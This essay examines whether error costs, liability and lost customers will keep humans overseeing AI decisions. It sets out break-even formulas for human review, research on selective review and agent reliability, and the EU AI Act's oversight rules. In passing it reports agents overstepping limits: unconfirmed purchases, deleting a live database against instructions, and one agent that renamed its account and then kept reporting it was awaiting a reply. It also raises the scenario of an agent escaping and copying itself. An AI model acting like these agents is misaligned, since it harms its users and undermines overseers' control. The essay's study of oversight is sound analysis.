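# Error costs, liability and distrust as reasons to keep humans in AI decisions

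## The argument and its terms

Organisations use artificial intelligence in their decisions in two broad ways. In the first, an AI-assisted human, such as a loan officer, a doctor or a tax official, takes advice or a draft from an AI system but still makes the decision. In the second, autonomous AI decides and acts without a person approving each decision. A long-standing worry in AI governance is that competition will push firms and states from the first arrangement to the second, even if no one thinks it is better.

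Suppose one lender replaces its loan officers with AI. It can answer applicants in seconds, at any hour, and charge less because it no longer pays the officers. Rival lenders lose applicants until they do the same or leave the business. Every lender might prefer a market in which all of them keep human decision-makers, but each would still remove its own because it would lose applicants if it were the only one to keep them. In game theory, the lender that moves first is called the defector, a player who breaks a restraint that the others keep. The same argument applies to states, which compete for economic or military advantage instead of market share.

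In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers plans to let AI systems take charge of the world outright. Mowshowitz concludes that the proposed alternatives are either worse or "severely unstable", except for not building superintelligent AI at all.

One reply accepts the competition and denies that the defector wins it. On this view full automation only looks cheap. The system makes mistakes nobody planned for, courts and insurers make someone pay, customers leave, and a sensible firm keeps its people without anyone ordering it to. For that conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

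1. Autonomous AI fails in ways that are costly and hard to foresee.
2. A human check prevents enough of the loss to repay what the check costs.
3. Whoever removes the human bears the loss.
4. The loss arrives before the gain from automation has decided the competition.
5. All of this stays true as AI improves.

The reply needs every premise. If AI fails badly but reviewers rarely notice, the failures are a reason to build better AI or use less of it, not to pay reviewers. Premise 2 therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a human reviewer notices and corrects. Premise 3 depends on the internalised share, the part of a loss that falls on the actor who caused it. A defector with a low internalised share keeps the savings while others bear most of the loss. Premise 4 is about timing. A defector that captures the market in two years will have put its careful rivals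 out of business even if it loses a ruinous lawsuit in the fifth.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

The clearest published version of the reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will change the economy over decades as people build products on it and reorganise their work around it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them while they do it. They grant that people will always be tempted to hand over ever larger tasks "end-to-end". But doing so also makes systems harder to understand and control, and they expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check.

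They predict that organisations will keep humans in control because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They add that regulation can and should strengthen both organisations' ability to keep humans in control and the necessity of doing so, rather than leaving this to markets alone.

The line about business sense contains the first three premises, which the essay supports unevenly. It gives good examples for premise 1. A tool from the health software company Epic, which predicts sepsis in patients, looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already identified. Premise 1 is about failures like this, which are obvious only afterwards. The essay gives much less support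 for premise 2. Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to supervise AI but don't estimate how much loss any of them prevents.

On premise 3 they turn to history, which makes a purely market-based reply harder to defend. They note that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, as in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries, in mining, and in early aviation. Firms could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races stopped once regulation made the firms carry those costs, so premise 3 was false in these industries until the law made it true. Their recent cases are mixed. They think some self-driving car firms lost their place in the market through carelessness, but that market forces did not suffice on social media, where it is hard to trace harm to the product.

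The essay also lists reasons why its optimism might fail, which correspond closely to the premises. The competitive benefits of AI might be so large that the usual patterns no longer hold, which would defeat premise 4. A deployer might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, because its failure could also destroy civilisation. This is an extreme case of premise 3 failing, since no company can pay for a loss of that size. Or a control failure at an inconspicuous deployer might spread far beyond it, for instance if an AI agent escapes and copies itself, and a small firm couldn't pay for that damage either.

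Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. This is a large limit, since the fear that states will race is most serious in war. An army that decides too slowly may lose before its opponent's errors matter, and many of those errors will harm people outside the country that made them. For civilian uses, they see no straightforward reason for states to race, since accidents from badly regulated AI happen mostly at home. They compare this with nuclear technology, where there was an arms race in weapons but not in power stations. They allow that a government locked in great-power rivalry could choose to accept accidents at home so that its AI industry wins, but in April 2025 they saw no sign of it.

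Premise 5 is probably the most open to challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the essay that a human paired with a chess AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real-world tasks resemble chess in this way, because in most of them trained people with good tools already perform nearly as well as possible. If they are wrong about a task, a human check on it is no longer worthwhile. In a May 2026 piece in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

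Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend premise 5 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* by arguing that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. That seems right about courts and customers, which don't vanish when models get better. But it helps the reply less than it might appear to, because liability puts a price on errors, and an AI that makes fewer errors costs less in damages. In the same guide they say that controlling AI without first aligning it (making it act as its developers and users intend) doesn't look particularly hard. They acknowledge in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) repeated this reservation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine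 learning conference, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives.

### Degrees of human involvement

"Keeping a human" can mean several arrangements, which differ greatly in what they cost and what they prevent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. With periodic audit, people examine the system before launch or at intervals afterwards, but nobody stands ready to stop a particular decision. Automatic stops need no one present at the critical moment. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure crosses a preset threshold, and a fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

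In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define the terms a little differently. Their human in the loop gives real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system, and they recommend this for medium and high risks. They reserve the human on the loop for low risks. In their examples from clinical trials, a researcher in the loop confirms the candidates an AI picks for a trial, while an AI with a human on the loop processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on only the cases it can't handle. They place the human in command above both, with final authority over the system. They also warn that review causes delay, which can be dangerous in an emergency, and can create a "moral crumple zone", where the person in the loop takes the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system.

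AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, which makes approval harder to do well, because a step can look fine on its own and still belong to a plan the user never wanted. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three practices for overseeing agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent as it goes. An Oregon State University abstract for a talk of the same title draws on fieldwork with scientists who use agents. It describes a gap between what users ask for and how agents pursue it, and concludes that approving the next step is not enough.

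Narayanan and Kapoor, the reply's best-known advocates, call human approval of every decision an extreme form of oversight. In most scenarios, they write, it "either devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. Losing to a less safe competitor is the original fear, which they concede for this one arrangement. A rubber stamp is hardly better. Its catch rate is near zero, so the firm pays a salary and gets almost no protection in return, though it may have someone to blame.

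So the reply can plausibly justify keeping a human in the loop only to approve the few decisions where a mistake would cause a very large loss or be impossible to reverse, or where the system flags its output as uncertain. For other decisions, it can justify a mixture of monitoring, audits and automatic stops. This arrangement makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, since one supervisor can cover many decisions. It also weakens the protection, because a supervisor can interrupt a loss only if it unfolds slowly enough.

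A system with a human on the loop is still autonomous AI, because nobody approves each decision. In its defensible form, then, the reply implies only that the defector will keep human supervisors, and the defector may still replace human decision-makers. This should be fairly reassuring to someone who mainly fears systems that nobody can stop, but much less so to someone who wants people to keep making the decisions.

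### Orders and costs

Legislatures can require human oversight without waiting for firms to find it profitable, as the European Union has done. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

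Nearly all of this describes a human on the loop. Only the fifth paragraph requires approval of each result, and only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this double check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. For everything else, the article doesn't specify at what level oversight must operate, as *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* points out in Tech Policy Press.

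Article 14 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product safety laws in Annex I. Under the original timetable, every rule of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already in use before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, which if anything rewards firms for automating early.

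By contrast, the costs on which the reply relies, such as damages awards, insurance premiums and lost customers, make failure expensive but let the firm decide how to respond. It can keep a human reviewer, test the system harder, give it narrower tasks, buy insurance, or pay when things go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor count both approaches as regulation, and distinguish rules about processes, such as standards and inspections, from rules about outcomes, such as liability. Article 14 belongs to the first group because it regulates the process.

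The essay states no preference between process rules and liability. In the May 2026 newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" interventions, which typically restrict activity before harm has appeared and burden people not directly responsible for it. They were writing about limits on which models companies may release, and they propose resilience instead, meaning defences spread across society. They don't propose liability in that piece, though it would avoid both objections, since it applies only after harm has occurred and falls on whoever caused it.

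A firm's choice to keep human reviewers for fear of lawsuits is unforced only in the narrow sense that no rule requires a human, and the firm may lawfully remove the reviewers and accept the consequences. Courts compel payment, so state power still backs the restraint. But under a negligence standard, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and if judges come to see a human check as part of reasonable care in some trade, liability starts to work much like an order. Other costs involve no compulsion. An agent that wipes its owner's database hurts the owner directly, and customers can leave without anyone's permission.

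This kind of restraint lasts only as long as it makes financial sense. If an AI system comes to make fewer costly errors alone than with a reviewer, liability law gives the firm a reason to remove the reviewer, where before it gave the firm a reason to keep one. A mandate would require the firm to keep the reviewer whether or not the reviewer was useful.

Liability is as exposed to politics as a mandate is, because a government that fears falling behind can narrow the right to sue as easily as it can postpone a rule. AIhub, a website about AI research, described a recent "regulatory retreat" in which the EU delayed enforcement of the AI Act and withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim for damage caused by AI. Relying on liability is harder still when a state automates its own decisions, because the state has a large say in whether the people it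 harms can sue it.

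## When a human check is worth its cost

Premise 2, that a human check repays its cost, comes down to arithmetic. Suppose an AI system has made a decision and a person could check it before it takes effect. Whether the firm gains by paying for the check depends on seven quantities:

- p, the AI's error rate
- L, the loss that an error causes
- d, the catch rate
- λ, the internalised share
- h, the cost of the review, including the cost of the delay
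- f, the rate at which the reviewer overturns correct decisions
- F, what it costs the firm when that happens

Without the check, the firm expects to lose p·λ·L. With it, the firm pays h, still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which come to p·(1 − d)·λ·L, and loses another (1 − p)·f·F on correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The check therefore lowers the firm's total cost when

**p·d·λ·L > h + (1 − p)·f·F**

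Suppose a lender's AI gets 2% of applications wrong, and the lender bears the full $2,000 cost of each error. A reviewer costs $6 per application, catches 60% of the errors, and overturns 1% of the correct decisions at a cost of $200 each. The review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $24 per application and costs $6 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $200 = $7.96, so it is worth doing. These figures are only illustrative, because measured error rates and catch rates differ greatly between tasks.

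Changing one number at a time gives the point at which the lender would do better without the reviewer:

| Quantity | In the example | The check stops paying when it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 2% | falls below about 0.67% |
| Catch rate, d | 0.60 | falls below about 0.20 |
| Internalised share, λ | 1 | falls below about 0.33 |
| Loss per error, L | $2,000 | falls below about $663 |
| Cost of review, h | $6 | rises above about $22 |
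| Wrongly overturned decisions, f | 1% | rises above about 9% |

AI progress affects this calculation by lowering the error rate. Once the system errs a third as often, the reviewer costs more than they save, even if the courts, the customers and the reviewer haven't changed. So premise 5 holds only if something offsets the falling error rate. The most likely candidate is L, which would rise if firms gave better systems more consequential decisions.

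If the lender bears only 30% of each loss, it saves money by removing the reviewer, because a $7.96 check that prevents $24 of harm spares the lender only $7.20. Borrowers would bear most of the remaining loss.

The table also makes the case for the check look more robust than it is, because several numbers can change at once. An error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 0.40 or an internalised share of 0.6 would each leave the check worthwhile, but all three together would cut the saving to $4.80, well below the cost.

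When companies compete on speed, the cost of delay may matter most. If waiting for the reviewer drives away one applicant in 25, and each lost applicant would have brought in $400 in profit, the delay costs $16 per application and wipes out nearly all the gain.

### Where the rule comes from

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler form of this rule, the standard cost-loss model, which it traces to 1977. Under that model, an answer goes to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. The lender would therefore review whenever the error rate exceeds $6/$2,000, or 0.3%. The true threshold is more than twice as high because this reviewer misses errors and spoils some good decisions.

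*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads fields from financial documents, and allows for reviewers who make mistakes. It finds that reviewing a field pays if and only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Here q is the chance that the field is already correct, r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss if the field is wrong. Since L differs from field to field, no single confidence cut-off suits them all. A firm that reviews everything below 90% confidence will check too many fields where an error costs little and too few where it costs a lot.

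Both versions treat the reviewer's performance as fixed, but it depends partly on how much effort the firm pays for. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts written by AI. In the instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A complete check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at close to 4.5%.

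Yet a single lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts. At an error rate of 2%, where a complete check takes more time than it saves, one lookup still saved time, though less than a minute per draft. As AI improves, a quick partial check can therefore remain worthwhile after a thorough one no longer is. The experiment can't show whether human reviewers would behave the same way, but a human who knows that errors are rare has the same reason to stop looking.

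### Sending only some cases to a person

Checking every output can cost as much as the AI saved. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking limits the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of error does. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu also focus on this cost in their work on verification. When checking is much cheaper than doing the work, as when software copies figures out of a form, the tool saves money even if people check every output. It doesn't if the work is mostly judgement, because checking then costs nearly as much as deciding.

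The usual way out is selective review, in which a person sees only the uncertain or high-stakes cases.

Suppose the lender's AI marks a tenth of its decisions as uncertain, and that 15.5% of these are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. Reviewing an uncertain decision saves $186 and costs about $7.70, while reviewing a confident one saves $6 and costs about $8. If the lender reviews only the uncertain tenth, its net gain rises from $16.04 to $17.83 per application, with a tenth of the reviewing. If the marked decisions were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, reviewing them would gain only $1.60 per application, so nearly all the value depends on the AI marking the decisions that are likely to be wrong.

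Selective review can also save money but let more errors through. In this example, 107 errors per 10,000 applications remain, compared with 80 when the reviewer sees everything. A lender that bears the whole loss would accept the extra 27 errors because catching them costs more than it saves, but the people affected by those errors might not.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for using a limited number of reviewers: rank the cases by expected saving and send people the highest-ranked ones until the saving reaches zero. It proves that, under this rule, each extra unit of reviewing capacity adds no more benefit than the one before. Review improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases sent, which may not be so, because cases that confuse an AI may confuse people too.

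Human review should also be compared with the best automatic alternative. A lender, for example, can avoid some bad loans without a reviewer by setting its AI to refuse borderline applicants. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this comparison and derives a maximum price for human review, above which a well-chosen automatic cut-off is cheaper.

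*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different AI systems need, given how well their stated confidence predicts their errors. READY, developed mainly at the company Scale AI, is a procedure for finding the cheapest form of human oversight that makes an AI agent reliable enough to use. The researchers tested it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. For each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence cut-off would go to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A cut-off passed only if the lower end of the estimated range for the system's reliability reached the target.

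GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audits correctly on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet 5 had put more confidence in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance. Across all 16 systems, this ability was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

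The existence of the gap deserves more weight than its exact size. Cut-offs could be set only at the confidence levels each system stated, so some systems needed far more human review than the target required. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and its confidence was more informative, yet it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

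A bigger limitation is that no person reviewed the cases, and the researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. When they lowered this to 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, a person had to review every case. A poor reviewer makes both selective automation and the review itself less valuable, so the firm may abandon one or the other.

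Agents that work through long tasks may be worse at signalling trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7 runs. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and in another 14 runs an agent expressed doubt without flagging a problem. Even if a firm had sent a person to check every flag and every expression of doubt, that person would have seen fewer than half of these failures.

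The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that agents rescued by noticing a mistake in time, and it can't show how often agents catch their errors overall. No human checked the annotations, either. Still, selective review misses the failures that nobody flags.

One remedy is to have people also review some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food assistance programme. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their accuracy target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. The AI could not detect some kinds of error at all, and only ordinary review could find those.

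### When a whole task goes to AI

Selective review starts from an AI that already does the work. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model the prior choice of who should do a task at all. In their Human–AI Task Allocation model, a firm compares human and AI candidates by their risk-adjusted cost:

**risk-adjusted cost = direct cost + s × risk**

Here, s is the firm's sensitivity to risk. The paper's symbol for it is λ, which is unrelated to the internalised share. A person's direct cost depends on skill and rank. An AI's includes a running cost that rises with its capability and a share of its training cost that shrinks as the firm deploys it more widely. The AI's risk is a weighted sum of reliability risk, compliance risk and reputational risk, which correspond closely to the errors, courts and customers in the reply.

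The firm can divide the task between candidates in any proportion, and each candidate's cost is proportional to its share. Moving a share δ from a person to an AI therefore changes the total cost by δ times the difference between their risk-adjusted costs. If moving the first 1% saves money, so does moving the last 1%, so the firm gives the whole task to the candidate with the lowest risk-adjusted cost.

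Suppose an employee costs $30 per insurance claim and carries $10 of risk, while an AI costs $2 and carries $45 of risk. With s = 1, the totals are $40 and $47, so the employee handles every claim. If the AI's risk falls to $37, its total drops to $39 and it handles every claim. Splitting the claims between them is optimal only if the totals are equal. Real firms may well change more gradually, since they face switching costs that the model omits and the AI's total falls below the employee's at different times for different tasks.

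In this model, people and AI can share a single task if their risk-adjusted costs are equal, or if an outside limit forces them to, such as a shortage of capacity or a legal minimum of human work. If the law requires people to handle 20% of insurance claims and the best AI is cheaper than every person, the firm gives people exactly 20%. A firm with several separate tasks can use both people and AI without such a rule if people are cheaper at some of the tasks, but each task still goes entirely to one or the other.

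The model doesn't include a person who reviews the AI's work, and it assumes that a finished task is worth the same whoever did it. But one could add "AI with a reviewer" as another option, with its own cost and risk. The firm would then choose the cheapest option, using the break-even formula to compare AI with a reviewer and AI alone.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that once giving the whole task to AI is optimal, it remains optimal if human costs stay fixed, switching costs are negligible, no outside limit binds, and the risk-adjusted cost of AI never rises.

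This follows almost directly from the assumptions, one of which is that the cost of using the AI, including risk, does not rise. A court that doubled damages, or a scandal that drove customers away, could lead the firm to return the task to people even while the AI itself was getting cheaper. So the theorem doesn't refute the reply, but it does mean that if better AI lowers the risk along with the price, the firm will have no reason of its own to bring the human back. Switching costs would make a return harder still, because a firm that has dismissed its experienced staff has to find and train new ones.

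### Losses that are hard to count

To use any of these models, someone has to estimate the risk of error. A firm can do this for common errors by counting past mistakes, but it may have no past examples of rare ones.

Suppose the lender's AI could also make a mistake costing $20 million, perhaps by letting a fraudster into its systems. A one in ten million chance of this per decision adds $2 to the expected loss, and a one in a million chance adds $20. The lender has made 100,000 decisions without such a mistake, but by the usual 95% statistical bound, the chance could still be up to about three in 100,000, which would add $600 per decision. The added loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to many times the $7.96 cost of the check. The lender also doesn't know whether a reviewer would catch a kind of mistake that nobody has seen before.

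READY's optional test for severe losses runs into the same difficulty. It uses conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In a test set of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases. Chatrath and colleagues say that when there is too little data, the verdict should be "insufficient evidence", and that the firm shouldn't relax its limit to get a pass.

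It is less clear what a firm should do next, which is awkward for the reply. Premise 1 includes the claim that AI fails in ways that are hard to foresee, and a cautious firm might keep its reviewer for that reason. But a firm under pressure to cut costs can point out that nobody has shown the reviewer to be worth the money, and count the unknown loss as zero.

Ordinary errors can also add up to a disaster if they are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists correlated errors as a possible addition to its rule. A flaw that makes the AI mishandle 10,000 similar applications, at $2,000 each, also costs $20 million. The break-even formula probably undervalues human review because it prices each decision separately, which leaves out the savings when a reviewer notices the pattern after the first few dozen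 errors and stops the rest.

Expected cost also ignores whether a loss would bankrupt the firm. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain cost of $20, but the two are very different for a lender with $5 million of capital. If the lender makes half a million decisions a year at those odds, it has about a 39% chance of at least one such loss within the year, which would bankrupt it. An owner who wants to stay in business would pay much more than $20 per decision to avoid that. The task allocation model can't represent this preference by raising s, because s magnifies small losses as well as losses that would bankrupt the lender. Someone would have to build the preference into the risk figure beforehand.

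Bankruptcy also has an opposite effect, because it limits what the lender can pay. The lender can lose only its $5 million, so it bears at most a quarter of the $20 million loss and its victims bear the rest. For that loss, λ is 0.25. Which effect matters more depends on who makes the decision. A founder with everything invested in the lender may keep the reviewer at almost any price, while shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies may prefer to risk the loss.

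## How AI agents fail, and how often

The break-even formula takes the AI's error rate as given. That rate is harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a system that makes single decisions, because an agent may take a hundred steps to finish one task. An agent's average success rate is also a poor guide to how much its failures will cost.

### What an average leaves out

Errors compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the result, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 90% of hundred-step tasks.

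These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents sometimes repair their mistakes, and repairing an error helps as much as avoiding it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its errors also completes 90% of hundred-step tasks.

Repair seems difficult because agents make mistakes early in a run and the failure becomes visible much later. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and another two thirds of the run passed before the failure became visible. No agent or tool fully undid the mistake, which is less surprising because the sample included only failed runs. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

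In one reported run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only one of those reports would probably have seen nothing wrong. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming its account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, so counting steps can overstate the danger.

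Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 clerks each misjudge 1% of the kinds of case they see, but have different weak points, so usually only one of them misjudges any given kind. If a firm replaces them with 100 copies of a model that also misjudges 1% of the kinds of case, the average error rate stays the same, but all 100 copies will get the same kinds wrong, perhaps for weeks before anyone notices.

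Some evidence for this comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It describes how an agent running on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a separate coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way for only 3% of tasks. These were repeated attempts at software problems, so they don't show how often copies would share errors in, say, lending. But they suggest that running the same model again is a weak check on its work. Two copies that each err on 1% of cases would both be wrong on one case in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong on nearly one in 100 if they had the same weak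 points.

Failures also differ widely in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the user's confirmation, and a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A success rate counts each of these as one failure. Suppose two agents both fail on 5% of tasks. If each of the first agent's failures costs $100, its expected loss is $5 per task. If one in 50 of the second agent's failures costs $50,000 and the rest cost $100, its expected loss is about $55 per task.

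### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton try to measure what the average leaves out. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, so the best-known evidence for premise 1 comes partly from people who already relied on that premise. They define twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failure is dangerous.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Newer models compared with older ones |
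|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take the same actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money | Little improvement |
| Robustness (three) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words a request differently | Most models already cope with failed tools and new formats; rewording still trips many of them |
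| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success much better on average, but is often no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm the violations do | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

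The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. In the other, τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another AI model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

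The score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that correctly handles a refund request in three of five identical attempts scores only 0.04, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This makes sense if the aim is predictability, because staff can learn to keep a task away from an agent that always gets it wrong. But a firm can't use the score to detect the risk of copies failing together, because an agent that fails on the same cases every time scores perfectly.

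Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. Across 24 months of new models, this score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The score's gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve the same task. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to their correct answers, an ability that selective review depends on.

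The direction of the finding seems sound, but its size depends on some debatable choices. The overall score leaves out safety, one of the areas in which newer models improved most, so progress may look slower than it would with safety included. The researchers had a good reason to leave it out, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They used only 26 tasks from τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. They also tested each benchmark with just one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and a better scaffold might have made the same models more reliable.

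Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would follow from perfect accuracy, but they consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect and will keep facing harder benchmarks. Under their metric, higher accuracy does raise the minimum possible consistency. If an agent's average accuracy is a, and a is above one half, its average consistency of outcome is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

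Their answer works for agents at the edge of what AI can do, where the tasks keep getting harder, but it is less convincing for a firm whose task stays the same. An airline's refund requests don't get harder each year as models improve, so its agent could become accurate enough to close the gap. Premise 1 is therefore more likely to hold for work that firms have just begun to automate than for routine work they automated years ago.

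### Time horizons

METR measures AI agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it would succeed four times in five, is much shorter. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

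To estimate horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

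Even the corrected figures are rough. When METR counted only the tasks it had never made public, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours.

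METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

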